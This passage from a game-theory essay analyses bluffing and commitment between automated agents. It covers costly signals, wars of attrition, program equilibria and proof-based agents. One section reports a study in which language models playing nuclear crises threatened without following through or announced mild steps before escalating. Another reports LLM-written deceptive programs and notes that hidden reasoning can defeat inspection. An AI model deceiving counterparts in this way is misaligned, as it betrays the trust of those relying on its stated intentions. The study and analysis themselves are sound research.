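Whether all flexible agents bluff depends on what happens to those that make no claim. If two flexible agents who make no claims both swerve and get 0, a bluff is worth making as long as targets call fewer than half of all claims. At the balance point, half the flexible agents bluff and targets call half the claims, so 5% of encounters end in a crash. But if staying silent marks an agent as weak and always gets it −1, it has nothing to lose by bluffing. Everyone then claims to be committed, so the claim carries no information. Targets hold on against everybody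 because the 10% chance of facing a committed agent is below the critical risk, and 10% of encounters end in a crash.

Slantchev points out that, contrary to a common claim, the side willing to run the greater risk doesn't always win, because the less willing side can exploit the other's uncertainty by bluffing. He also questions the claim that a more resolute defender will face fewer challenges. Weak challengers are more reluctant to take on a defender known to be resolute, so a challenge is stronger evidence that the challenger is resolute too. This makes the defender more likely to back down, which makes challenging more tempting for weak challengers.

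### Signals that cost something

To distinguish themselves from bluffers, committed agents need a signal that bluffers would be unwilling to copy. A more forceful threat isn't enough, because bluffers can make one too. The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of signal in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A leader sinks costs by spending money up front that can't be recovered, for instance by mobilising troops. A leader ties hands by arranging to face a penalty only for backing down, for instance by making a public pledge that voters will punish the leader for breaking.

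Suppose that agents who send no signal get −1, as in the second case above, and that an agent can burn money in public. A bluffer who burns s and is believed gets 1 − s, which is better than −1 only if s is less than 2. So burning 2 or more is a sign of real commitment. A committed agent is willing to pay this because it would otherwise crash and get −10, so it would gain by burning any amount less than 11 if this made the other side yield. However, the signal uses up everything the committed agent hoped to win, since it burns 2, wins 1 and ends up with −1.

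An agent that ties its hands loses nothing if the other side yields. Suppose it posts a deposit of 8 that it forfeits if it backs down. This is too small to bind it, as shown earlier. But a bluffer that posts the deposit gets +1 if the target yields and −9 if the target calls, so bluffing is worthwhile only when the chance of a call is below one in five. A deposit above 9 does bind the agent, so a flexible agent that posts one is no longer bluffing.

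In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by tying their hands or by sinking costs. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. Fearon recognised that real leaders sometimes seem to bluff and left this as a puzzle.

A designer should be careful about inferring anything from money that another agent has spent. Burning 2 units proves nothing if that agent secretly values the prize at 5, or if its owner has told it to win regardless of expense. Spending separates committed agents from bluffers only if the observer knows roughly what a bluffer would gain.

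### The war of attrition

Losses can also mount gradually while both sides wait. Slantchev describes a strategy of limited retaliation, in which a country destroys one enemy city at a time and offers to stop after each. The threat to its remaining cities puts pressure on the enemy. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, proposed a doctrine of limited nuclear strikes in 1962. The Soviet Union, which had many imprecise missiles and couldn't retaliate in kind, replied that no nuclear war could be limited.

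In a war of attrition, both sides suffer for as long as the contest lasts, and the first to quit loses. Maynard Smith analysed it in 1974 to explain disputes that animals settle by displaying at each other until one leaves. If an animal's quitting time were predictable, its rival could win by waiting a moment longer. In equilibrium, each animal therefore quits at random, at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between quitting and staying.

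Suppose that during each minute in which both purchasing agents' claims stand, there is a 1% chance that the provider sells the block to somebody else. An agent that waits one more minute gains 2 if its rival quits, because it gets +1 instead of −1, and loses 9 if the provider sells, because it gets −10 instead of −1. If h is the chance that the rival quits in that minute, the expected gain equals the expected loss when 2h = 9 × 1%, so h is 4.5%.

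Each minute there is thus a 4.5% chance that the first agent quits, a 4.5% chance that the second does and a 1% chance of a crash. The standoff lasts ten minutes on average and ends in a crash one time in ten. If the provider were ten times as impatient, both agents would quit ten times as fast, and one standoff in ten would still end in a crash. Each agent's average payoff is (0.45 × 1) + (0.45 × −1) + (0.1 × −10) = −1, so it might as well have quit at the start. The single-move game, where each driver expects −0.1 and crashes happen one time in a hundred, is much kinder to them, because both drivers can swerve at once. (The war of attrition also has equilibria in which one side quits immediately because it is sure that the other never will.)

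In *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul model bargaining with hidden commitment. Two people bargain over how to divide something, and each has a small chance of being an obstinate type that always demands the same share and refuses anything less. A rational bargainer who admits to being rational ends up conceding, so rational bargainers imitate the obstinate ones. The result is a war of attrition. Each side's reputation for obstinacy grows as time passes without a concession, and both sides become certain at the same moment that the other is obstinate. When offers can follow each other quickly, the outcome hardly depends on who makes offers when.

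This last condition determines which agent has the advantage. Suppose the first purchasing agent has a 10% chance of being obstinate, the second has a 5% chance, and both know this. With quitting rates of 4.5% a minute, a reputation for obstinacy takes about 51 minutes to grow from 10% to certainty, and about 67 minutes from 5%. If both started from these levels, a flexible second agent would still be waiting after it knew that its rival would never quit. The second agent therefore gives way at the very beginning half of the time. If it stays in, the estimated chance that it is obstinate rises from 5% to 10%, the same as the first agent's.

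A flexible second agent still averages −1. A flexible first agent wins at once half the time and otherwise gets −1, so it averages 0. A difference of five percentage points in reputation therefore raises the first agent's average payoff a whole unit above the second's, even though neither agent is likely to be obstinate. This gives owners a reason to include a few truly obstinate agents in their fleets. If both sides do this, some standoffs will be between two agents that never quit.

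### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

These calculations all assume that agents know the odds and act on them. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026) studied how language models behave when each can see only the other's words and past moves. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

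The models chose from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. They saw descriptions of the options but not the scores Payne gave them, which ran from −95 to 1,000, with the first use of a nuclear weapon against a military target at 450. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which could be different. Both sides acted simultaneously, and whoever took the more escalatory action gained territory. A big enough lead ended the game. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that pushed them one to three steps further up the ladder, and the other side couldn't tell that it was an accident.

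Payne counted an action as matching its signal if the two were within 50 points of each other. By this measure GPT-5.2 matched 75% of the time, Claude 72% and Gemini 50%. When GPT-5.2 departed from its signal, it more often did less than it had announced, while Claude more often did more. Payne also broke down Claude's record by level of escalation:

| Level | Matched signal | Did less than signalled | Did more than signalled |
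|---|---|---|---|
| Low (below 200) | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle (200–500) | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| High (above 500) | 40% | 0% | 60% |

He interprets this as a deliberate strategy by Claude to build trust when little was at stake and exploit it later. Only the third column shows bluffing, in the sense of claiming more resolve than one has. At the higher levels, Claude mostly did the opposite, announcing a moderate step and taking a drastic one.

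The way the table was made probably exaggerates the contrast, though. Payne's description suggests he sorted the turns by action. If so, a nuclear threat followed by a border skirmish belongs in the "low" row, and the zero in the "high" row doesn't show that Claude never bluffed about extreme measures. If he also used the 50-point margin here, it made matches easier at conventional levels. Most conventional options are about 10 points apart, so an action can be several steps from its signal and still match, but most nuclear options are at least 75 points apart, so a difference of one step usually counts as a mismatch.

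Payne counted 285 conditional threats ("if you do X, I will do Y"), and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only 27% of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often didn't carry them out. Claude came to describe GPT-5.2 as a bluffer in its written reasoning. But Payne doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened, so it is hard to know whether the threats had a modest effect or none.

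Results were very different in games with deadlines. In the nine games whose only limit was 40 turns, Claude won all six of its games against other models, and GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models. In the twelve games with deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, GPT-5.2 won six out of eight and Claude two out of six. We would expect roughly this pattern if restraint is worth more when there is always another turn. But Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the two effects.

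One of those games shows how an opponent can learn the wrong lesson from a bluff. On turn 18 GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear threat worth 350 but took a conventional action worth 80. On turn 19 Gemini concluded that its opponent was bluffing, but GPT-5.2 signalled a campaign of nuclear strikes worth 725 and chose that action. An accident then turned it into full-scale nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached full-scale war in one other game, also by accident, after choosing a final nuclear warning. Both escalations were examples of what Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance.

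No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. Payne finds this alarming, but the rules partly explain it. The side that escalated less lost territory, and several scenarios told the models that backing down would bring disaster. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose full-scale nuclear war. Short of that, escalating was often the best response to an opponent who escalated, so much of the contest wasn't Chicken. Payne compares its structure to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

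There are other reasons for caution. Payne notes that 21 games are too few to be confident about every pattern and that newer models would soon replace these three, as they since have. The instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, so Gemini was partly following them when it wrote that its unpredictability was a strategic asset. One appendix describes the signals as a way to communicate within a turn, but according to another, neither side saw the other's current signal until the turn was over. Signals could therefore build or ruin a reputation, but they couldn't make anyone back down in the same turn.

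### Benchmarks with and without messages

In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had ten open-weight language models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, play each other in single rounds of five games, including Chicken. In Chicken, the 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 4.1 went straight in 96% of rounds, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions never did. Those two had the highest scores, at 87.5 and 87.3 out of 100, and the 8-billion version had the lowest, at 69.6. On the standard table too, swerving has a higher average payoff than going straight once more than one opponent in ten goes straight.

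An assessor can't infer from this how a model family behaves, let alone language models in general. These figures measure only actions and payoffs, so they also don't show whether the models keep their word.

*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that question. It tested 11 models and 50 people on 24 games that mix cooperation and conflict, both with and without messages. One of the models, Claude Opus 4.5, judged what the players wrote, including whether their words agreed with their actions. But the reported communication scores combine this with style and strategic effectiveness, so they don't show how often players did what they said they would. Models built for lengthy reasoning often reasoned well but communicated poorly, and people were more consistent than models across what they did, thought and said. Because Claude scored its own messages as well as its rivals',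 an assessor has reason to check such scores against the players' moves.

### Measuring an agent's bluffs

An assessor can run this check on a single agent fairly simply, by having it announce a move before each standoff, recording what it then chooses, and comparing the two. The assessor should sort the results by announcement, so that extreme threats the agent doesn't carry out stay visible, and should record the chosen action before any accident alters it. Bluffs, where the agent does less than it announced, and ambushes, where it does more, need separate counts because they can cancel out in an average and make an agent that often does both look perfectly honest.

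The agent should also face a scripted opponent that never yields. A successful bluff can't be detected from the agent's actions, because once the other side yields, the bluffer can go straight as it said it would. If every target in the earlier example had yielded, all 55 claimants would have appeared to keep their word, although 45 of them were bluffing. An opponent that never yields would expose all 45. Each trial should start afresh so that the agent can't learn what the script does.

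Even if an agent backs down every time the script calls its threat, the assessor needs 15 trials to conclude, by the conventional 5% standard, that its threats aren't worth yielding to. An agent that kept its threats 2 times in 11, just often enough to make yielding worthwhile, would still back down 14 times in a row about 6% of the time, and 15 times in a row just under 5% of the time. Comparing models takes more trials. Mammadli and colleagues needed about 150 repetitions before the number of differences they could detect between models levelled off. The assessor should also repeat the test with and without a deadline, and at several levels of stakes, because GPT-5.2 would have looked harmless to anyone who tested it only in open-ended games.

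The gap between an agent's threats and its actions doesn't show whether it planned to deceive, changed its mind or misjudged its own resolve. A designer who wants to fix the behaviour needs to know which, and might start with the agent's private reasoning, though this may not be what drove the choice. The reason makes little difference to the other agent, because a threat carried out only one time in ten is below the critical risk.

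## Checking a commitment by reading the other agent's code

An agent that can read its rival's program may not have to guess whether the rival is bluffing. It can try to work out from the code what the rival will do, which we call inspection. Inspection also allows a new kind of strategy, in which a program's action depends on what it finds in its rival's code.

Suppose the two firms that want tonight's block of processors must each give their purchasing agent's code to the cloud provider at eleven o'clock. The provider gives each program a copy of the other's code, runs both, and acts on their choices. Withdrawing counts as swerving and holding on as going straight. This is a program game, in which each player chooses only which program to submit, and each program reads the other's code and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player would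 gain by submitting a different one.

R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 described programs that cooperate with exact copies of themselves. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in a 2004 paper of that name. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) also applies the theory to companies that read each other's bylaws, so the "code" need not be software.

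Reading code doesn't remove any of Chicken's pure equilibria. If one firm submits a program that always goes straight and the other submits one that always swerves, neither can gain by switching programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same is true of every pure equilibrium in every game played by programs that can read each other's code. But programs that use what they read can create new equilibria in three main ways.

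### Comparing the text

The simplest way is to compare the other program's text with your own:

```
if the other program's code is identical to mine:
    swerve
otherwise:
    go straight
```

If both firms submit this program, both swerve and get 0. If one firm submits anything else, the texts no longer match, so the other firm's program goes straight. The firm that changed then gets −1 if its new program swerves and −10 if it doesn't. Neither firm can gain by changing its program alone, so this is a program equilibrium. Mutual swerving isn't stable in the ordinary game, but it is here because a firm can't switch to going straight without changing its code, which makes the other program go straight too.

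The program is a conditional commitment, a binding rule whose action depends on what the other side has committed to. Tennenholtz used the same rule to get cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Text comparison can't distinguish trivial differences from important ones. An extra space or a renamed variable is enough to make two otherwise identical programs fail the check, and two firms that write their own software will never produce the same file by accident. A mismatch that would lead to mutual defection in a Prisoner's Dilemma leads to a crash in Chicken.

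### Running the other program

A program could ignore the wording and look at behaviour instead, by running the other program to see what it does:

```
run the other program, with my code as its input
do whatever it does
```

This works against a program that always swerves or always goes straight. But if both firms submit it, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, so neither ever reaches a decision.

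Caspar Oesterheld solved this problem in *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) by having the program stop at random:

```
with probability 5%:
    swerve
otherwise:
    run the other program, with my code as its input
    do whatever it does
```

Each simulated program now has a 5% chance of swerving without simulating another, so the chain ends after 20 programs on average. The last program swerves, the program simulating it copies that move, and so on back to the start. Both firms' programs therefore swerve, even if they are written in different programming languages.

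A firm that replaced its copy with a program that always goes straight would win 5% of the time and crash 95% of the time, for an average of −9.45. Oesterheld's rule gives an exact equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the chance of stopping is small enough, but it falls just short of one in the standard Chicken table. A program that very occasionally goes straight can gain slightly against it, because the program wins 1 when it alone goes straight and loses 1 when only its rival does, and the rival goes straight only 95% as often. The program does best by going straight about once in 380 games, which earns it an average of 0.00007, too little to matter in practice.

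The bigger problem is that a program that copies its rival will usually crash into one that is committed to going straight. Changing the last line to "do the opposite of what it does" fixes this. The new program always yields to programs that always go straight, and it goes straight 95% of the time against those that always swerve. But testing it only against such simple opponents would not reveal a problem that appears when it meets its own copy. Its action then depends on whether the chain of simulations has an odd or an even number of programs in it. Each copy goes straight about 49% of the time, so they crash in 24% of games and average −2.4 each.

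Simulation can also be slow, because a program has to run all of its rival's computation as well as its own. If the rival's program never finishes, the simulation won't either.

### Proving what the other program will do

A program can also try to prove how its rival will behave without running the rival's code. A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it. Logicians can represent programs as numbers, so the standard axioms for whole numbers, called Peano arithmetic, are enough to prove facts about programs. The crudest way to search for a proof is to check every possible string of characters in order.

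We assume that the proof system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. If a program finds a proof that its rival swerves, the rival will swerve. Finding no proof is much less informative, because the statement may be false, true but unprovable, or provable only with a proof that is too long for the search. Critch and colleagues give the example of proving that a one-line program that always defects will defect. Ten characters aren't enough to write that proof, but a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, certainly are.

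They study a program called DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". In Chicken it becomes:

```
search for a proof that the other program swerves against me
if there is one:
    swerve
otherwise:
    go straight
```

When DUPOC meets its own copy, each program will swerve only if it first proves that the other will, which seems to depend on the other proving it first. In the Prisoner's Dilemma version, both programs cooperate, as long as they can search for a proof for long enough. When Critch and colleagues put this version to about 100 computer science students and staff, about 95% guessed that the search would fail and both programs would defect.

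### Löb's theorem

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement P, the proof system can prove P whenever it can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true".

This is stranger than it looks. In a sound system, "if P has a proof, then P is true" holds for every P, so one might expect the system to be able to prove it for every P. Löb showed that it can do so only for statements that it can prove anyway. The argument starts from a P for which the system does prove it, and goes like this:

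1. Let Ψ be the sentence "if Ψ has a proof, then P is true". Sentences can refer to themselves in this way thanks to a technique of Kurt Gödel's.
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that Ψ has a proof. Put this together with Ψ itself and you have a proof of P.
3. So if Ψ has a proof, P has a proof, and we assumed that if P has a proof then P is true. Therefore, if Ψ has a proof, P is true.
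4. The last sentence of step 3 is Ψ, and we have just proved it. So Ψ has a proof.
5. It follows from steps 3 and 4 that P is true. The system can carry out all of this reasoning itself, so it proves P.

Critch and colleagues recall the logician Raymond Smullyan's story of a cure that works if and only if the patient believes it will. By Löb's theorem, a patient who knows this and reasons like a proof system will come to believe that the cure will work, and so it will.

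Now let P be "both copies of DUPOC swerve". If P has a proof, each copy will find a proof that the other swerves and so will swerve, which makes P true. The system can prove this implication from the code alone. By Löb's theorem it can therefore prove P, so both copies find a proof and swerve.

Mutual swerving is then a program equilibrium. If one firm replaces DUPOC with a program that goes straight against DUPOC, there can be no proof that the new program swerves, so DUPOC goes straight too and the firm gets −10. Unlike text comparison, this method also works when the two programs' texts differ. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents a family of such programs for that game, which cooperate with programs unlike themselves but never with one that defects against them.

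DUPOC defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. This rule keeps it safe in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Chicken it makes DUPOC drive straight and crash into any opponent that is certain not to swerve.

### Two agents that would rather not crash

A program built for Chicken should try to do the opposite of what its opponent does. There are two natural ways to write one, and they differ only in what the program does when it finds no proof. Agent A swerves by default:

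```
search for a proof that the other program swerves against me
if there is one:
    go straight
otherwise:
    swerve
```

Agent B goes straight by default:

```
search for a proof that the other program goes straight against me
if there is one:
    swerve
otherwise:
    go straight
```

For now, assume idealised proof search, where the agents find any proof that exists, however long it is. (Arbital's *Modal combat* describes this as giving each agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop.)

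Suppose A plays against a copy of itself and finds a proof that the copy swerves. A then goes straight. But the copy is running the same code on the same input, so it also goes straight, which makes the proved statement false. A sound proof system can't prove a false statement, so both searches fail and both agents swerve. That A swerves against A is therefore true, but the system can't prove it.

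When B plays against a copy of itself, a proof that the other agent goes straight would make both of them swerve, so the proof's conclusion would again be false. Both searches therefore fail, both agents go straight, and they crash.

Let P be the statement "A goes straight and B swerves" when A meets B. If P has a proof, A will find a proof that B swerves, so A will go straight. B will likewise find a proof that A goes straight, so B will swerve. This makes P true. By Löb's theorem, P therefore has a proof, so A wins and B loses, even though B looks tougher.

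Both agents yield to a program that always goes straight. A finds no proof that it swerves, because it doesn't, so A swerves by default. B easily proves that it goes straight, and swerves for that reason. Both also go straight against a program that always swerves. The payoffs to the agent in each row are:

| | Against A | Against B | Against "always straight" | Against "always swerve" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
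| **Agent A** | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| **Agent B** | −1 | −10 | −1 | +1 |

A does at least as well as B against all four opponents. It also never crashes with any program, because it goes straight only when it has proved that the other program swerves.

But real programs have to stop searching at some point. The limit doesn't affect the results for A against A or B against B, because those searches would fail anyway, but it does affect the result for A against B. If the programs can only search for very short proofs, neither finds one, so by default A swerves, B goes straight, and B wins. Critch and colleagues use a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches, and by the same reasoning A wins once both limits are long enough. B's owner would therefore prefer that B search less, because a version of B that never finds a proof always goes straight, and A swerves in response.

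None of the pairs (A, A), (A, B) and (B, B) is a program equilibrium, because A and B both swerve against a program that always goes straight. A firm that expects to face A gets +1 by submitting that program, whereas submitting A would get it 0 and submitting B −1. Mutual swerving is stable between two copies of DUPOC only because DUPOC goes straight against such a program, so the two crash.

### The "Modal Chicken" post

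*Modal Chicken*, an informal post by an amateur who invited corrections, describes an attempt to design programs of this kind. The goal was an agent that always swerves against itself and swerves only if its opponent doesn't. No program without randomness can do both, because it must take the same action as its copy when the two meet.

The main agent in *Modal Chicken*, CarefulBot, is our agent B. *Modal Chicken* correctly concludes that CarefulBot goes straight against a program that always swerves and swerves against one that never does. But it wrongly claims that CarefulBot swerves against itself, as we have just seen. Commenters found the mistake, which was to assume that if CarefulBot swerves, there must be a proof that it does. One of them suggested renaming this agent BoldBot and using the name CarefulBot for a program that swerves unless it proves that the other does, which is our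 agent A. The post also describes a more complicated agent, AstuteBot, but a commenter pointed out that the verbal description and the attempt to make it precise don't match, so it is hard to know what to check.

The most interesting claim, made in the comments, concerns two A's that use different proof systems, where the stronger system has an extra axiom stating that the weaker one is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. The commenter argued that the agent with the stronger system wins. The proof was sketchy, but the result is correct. To go straight, the weaker agent would need a proof that the stronger one swerves, and therefore that the stronger one's search fails. An inconsistent system proves everything, so a search can only fail in a consistent one. The weaker system would then have proved that a system stronger than itself is consistent, but Gödel showed that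 a consistent system can't even prove its own consistency. The stronger system can reproduce this argument, so it proves that the weaker agent swerves, and the stronger agent goes straight.

Swapping "swerve" and "go straight" throughout A turns it into B, so when two B's with different proof systems meet, the stronger one swerves and the weaker one wins. The commenter also noticed this but wasn't sure of it. So whether better reasoning helps an agent in Chicken depends on what the agent does when it can't find a proof.

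### What programs can agree on, and what they can't settle

Mutual swerving by two text-comparing programs is one of many program equilibria. Tennenholtz, and then Adam Kalai and co-authors in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), worked out which payoffs a program equilibrium can give. Any payoffs that the players could reach by some combination of actions are possible, as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself against an opponent trying to hurt it. Such results are called folk theorems because game theorists knew an early one, for repeated games, before anyone published it.

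In the standard table, the worst an opponent can do to you is go straight, and you can then get −1 by swerving. The two payoffs never add up to more than 0. The folk theorem therefore covers every pair of payoffs where each is at least −1 and their sum is at most 0.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes how such equilibria work. Each firm's program plays its part in an agreed plan if the other firm's program is the agreed one, and otherwise punishes that firm by going straight. Suppose the plan is for the first firm to get +0.5 on average and the second −0.5. The first firm's program tosses a fair coin to decide whether to go straight, and the second firm's program always swerves. A firm that submits any other program gets −1 at best, so neither has a reason to deviate. No equilibrium can give a firm less than −1, since it could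 always submit a program that swerves.

Critch and colleagues explain that Tennenholtz lets programs toss coins while they run, whereas Kalai's group uses programs without randomness and lets their owners choose among them at random. Both versions give the same set of payoffs for the standard table. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, however, considers matching pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. If the programs in this game are proof-based and can't toss coins, there is no equilibrium, even if the owners choose their programs at random.

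The folk theorem shows that the firms can avoid crashing in equilibrium, but it doesn't determine who yields. The possible equilibrium payoffs include every division from +1 and −1 to −1 and +1, as well as wasteful results such as −1 for both, which is no better than the war of attrition. Each firm will want the equilibrium that gives it +1. If each submits the program for its preferred equilibrium, neither program recognises the other and the firms crash.

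Choosing a program can itself be a game of Chicken. Suppose each firm must choose between agent A and a program that always goes straight. If both submit A, each gets 0. If only one does, it gets −1 and the other gets +1. If neither does, each gets −10. These are the payoffs in the standard table, so letting the agents read each other's code has only moved the standoff from midnight to eleven o'clock, when the firms choose their programs.

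The theorem also assumes that both sides know the payoffs, which real rivals often don't. DiGiovanni and Clifton extend it to private information, with programs that reveal their owners' secrets only to programs that will do the same. In one of their examples, a country could avoid a war by letting inspectors see how strong its army is, but the inspectors would also discover where to attack it. The country can safely let them in if it first sees that the other side is bound not to use what they learn.

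### Proofs that a computer has checked

Arguments about programs that reason about each other are easy to get wrong, as "Modal Chicken" illustrates, and even experts make mistakes. Critch and colleagues described a program, DIMCID, that defects if it can prove the statement "if DIMCID cooperates, then its opponent defects." They said that it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues prove that it defects against every opponent, given a long enough search. If DIMCID found a proof of that statement, it would defect, and the statement would be true because DIMCID doesn't cooperate. So the statement is true if it has a proof, and by Löb's theorem it has one. In Chicken, a designer who used this program to go straight only against aggressive opponents would find that it always goes straight.

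Duclaux and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They believe theirs is the first computer-checked treatment of programs with limits on proof length. The Lean code came to about 159,000 lines and took two months. Language models from Anthropic wrote most of it, but nobody needs to trust the models, because Lean rejects any proof with a gap.

They studied twelve programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma. These form 78 pairs, counting each program against itself, and the team determined the result for 69. In each of the other nine, one program has to prove that another program's search fails, using a proof no longer than that search's own length limit. Nobody knows whether proofs that short exist.

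One of their results doesn't depend on the payoffs, so it applies directly to Chicken. If you exchange the two actions everywhere in both programs' code, the programs' choices are exchanged too, because exchanging the actions throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The exchange turns A into B, so two A's that swerve become two B's that crash, as we found. It also follows that A and B take opposite actions whenever their limits are equal.

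The team's simulations don't carry over in the same way. They started 1,000 populations with random mixtures of eight programs and let the more successful programs spread. All 1,000 ended up fully cooperative, or 959 if they assumed that the undecided searches succeed. But DUPOC, which survived in all 1,000 of the fully cooperative populations, can afford to turn down defectors in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken it would pay for each refusal with a crash. (They also studied programs that get only partial information about each other.)

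Few of these programs could find their proofs in practice. The time needed to try every string grows exponentially with the length of the proof, and Duclaux and colleagues call such searches impractical. But Critch and colleagues noticed that the programs finish in a fraction of a second if they happen to try the right proof first. An agent that wants a rival to believe its commitment could therefore send a proof along with its code. The rival would then only have to check the proof, which is quick.

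### Language models as authors and readers

Language models are the most likely readers and writers of most agents' code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well leading models could predict and classify what such code does. They also had models write programs to play against each other, in pairs and in evolving populations, and let the models revise these programs over repeated games. Some programs cooperated, some maximised their own payoff, and some were deceptive.

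They see these games as a workable way to study and encourage cooperation between models. For someone assessing a commitment, though, the deceptive programs are the important finding, because they appeared even though the other side could read every line. A model that judges code by reading it can be wrong in a way that a sound proof can't. If a rival's program will withdraw its claim at midnight, there is no valid proof that it will hold on, however cleverly it is written.

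## Why inspection defeats bluffs, and where inspection fails

A program that bluffs must contain the instruction to back down. Suppose one firm's purchasing agent runs this code:

```
announce "I will go straight whatever you do"
wait until the last moment
if the other side is still going straight:
    swerve
otherwise:
    go straight
```

If the rival's agent can read the bluffer's code, it can ignore the announcement and check what the program does when the rival goes straight. The program swerves, so the rival goes straight and gets +1, and the bluffer gets −1. Two flexible agents that make no claims both swerve and get 0, so the bluffer would have done better to stay silent.

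A committed agent's program has no branch that swerves. An opponent who reads it finds only an instruction to go straight, and swerves. Inspection therefore defeats bluffs but not real commitments. An owner who had planned to bluff can either keep quiet or turn the bluff into a commitment by deleting the branch that swerves. Inspection may thus leave fewer bluffers but more agents that would crash rather than swerve.

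The argument depends on a flexible agent getting a payoff of 0 when it stays silent. If readers inspected silent agents too, they would see that a flexible one swerves under pressure and would go straight against it, as they would against a bluffer. Bluffing would then leave the agent no worse off than silence, so the argument works best where readers inspect only agents that claim to be committed.

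### Kokotajlo's claim that bluffing is impossible

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put the point strongly in *The Commitment Races problem*. He was writing about acausal bargaining, in which agents that may never communicate base their choices on predictions of each other's reasoning. In this setting, he wrote, many others observe your thoughts and act on what they see, so "bluffing is impossible". He described the post's claims as strong but "weakly held", and added that this was just his own take. (He also thought that agents would feel constant pressure to commit before thinking for long.)

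His conclusion follows if the observers can see and understand all of the thoughts that determine the choice before they have to act. An agent that shows them one line of reasoning but decides by another, hidden one could still bluff. So could an agent that is wrong about its own resolve. If it sincerely expects to hold on but would give in at midnight, an observer who reads its thoughts at eleven will find only determination. The observer has to predict what the agent will think later, which is harder than seeing what it thinks now. A short fixed program is easier to predict because the same few lines run at both times.

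### How good inspection has to be

Inspection can stop bluffing without being perfect. Take the earlier population, where 1 agent in 10 is truly committed and some of the flexible agents claim to be. Let d be the detection rate, the chance that a reader recognises a bluff. Assume for now that readers never mistake a real commitment for a bluff. A caught bluffer gets −1, and an agent that claims nothing gets 0. If readers yield to every claim that passes inspection, a bluff is worth:

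(1 × (1 − d)) + (−1 × d) = 1 − 2d

This is negative once d exceeds 1/2. If readers catch six bluffs in ten, and flexible agents know it, none of them will bluff.

When the detection rate is below 1/2, inspection encourages bluffing. A claim that has passed inspection is more believable than an unchecked one, so more agents can bluff before targets stop yielding. Without inspection, 45 out of 100 agents can bluff alongside the 10 committed ones. At a detection rate of 25%, 60 can bluff, because readers catch 15 and the other 45 get through. At 40%, 75 can bluff, and again 45 get through.

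At the balance point, targets call just enough of the claims that pass to make bluffing worth 0:

| Detection rate | Flexible agents that bluff | Passing claims that targets call | Encounters that end in a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 25% | 67% | 33% | 3.3% |
| 40% | 83% | 17% | 1.7% |
| Above 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Crashes become rarer even as bluffs become more common, because targets call fewer claims and so collide with fewer committed agents. Until bluffing stopped, an assessor who counted only bluffs would think inspection was making things worse.

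A fine lowers the detection rate needed to deter bluffing. If the cloud provider fines every caught bluffer 8 units, catching just over one bluff in ten is enough, since nine wins of 1 only balance one loss of 9. Without a fine, if staying silent brings −1, every flexible agent bluffs at any detection rate below 100%. Once readers catch at least half of the bluffs, the claims that pass inspection are credible enough for readers to yield to, so the crashes stop, but undetected bluffers still win.

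### Mistaking a commitment for a bluff

A reader can also mistake a real commitment for a bluff, go straight, and crash. This is worse than yielding to a bluffer, because the reader loses 9 units instead of 2.

A reader can easily mistake a committed program for one that swerves. The program may contain a function for withdrawing claims, copied from a standard library but never used. Or the reader may search for a proof that the program goes straight, run out of time, and wrongly conclude that it swerves.

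Even occasional misreadings bring some bluffing back. Suppose readers catch 80% of bluffs but also flag 20% of real commitments as bluffs. If nobody bluffed, every flag would be a false alarm, so sensible readers would yield to flagged agents too, and flexible agents would then gain by bluffing. At the balance point, about 11 of the 90 flexible agents bluff. Readers flag 9 of these and 2 of the 10 committed agents, so the chance that a flagged agent is committed is 2/11, which equals the critical risk. Readers go straight against five in eight flagged agents, and 1.25% of encounters end in a crash.

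That is still a quarter of the crash rate without inspection. But if the crash payoff is −1,000, a reader should refuse to yield to an agent it has flagged as a bluffer only if real bluffers outnumber committed agents by at least about 500 to 1 among those it flags. Otherwise, it should yield.

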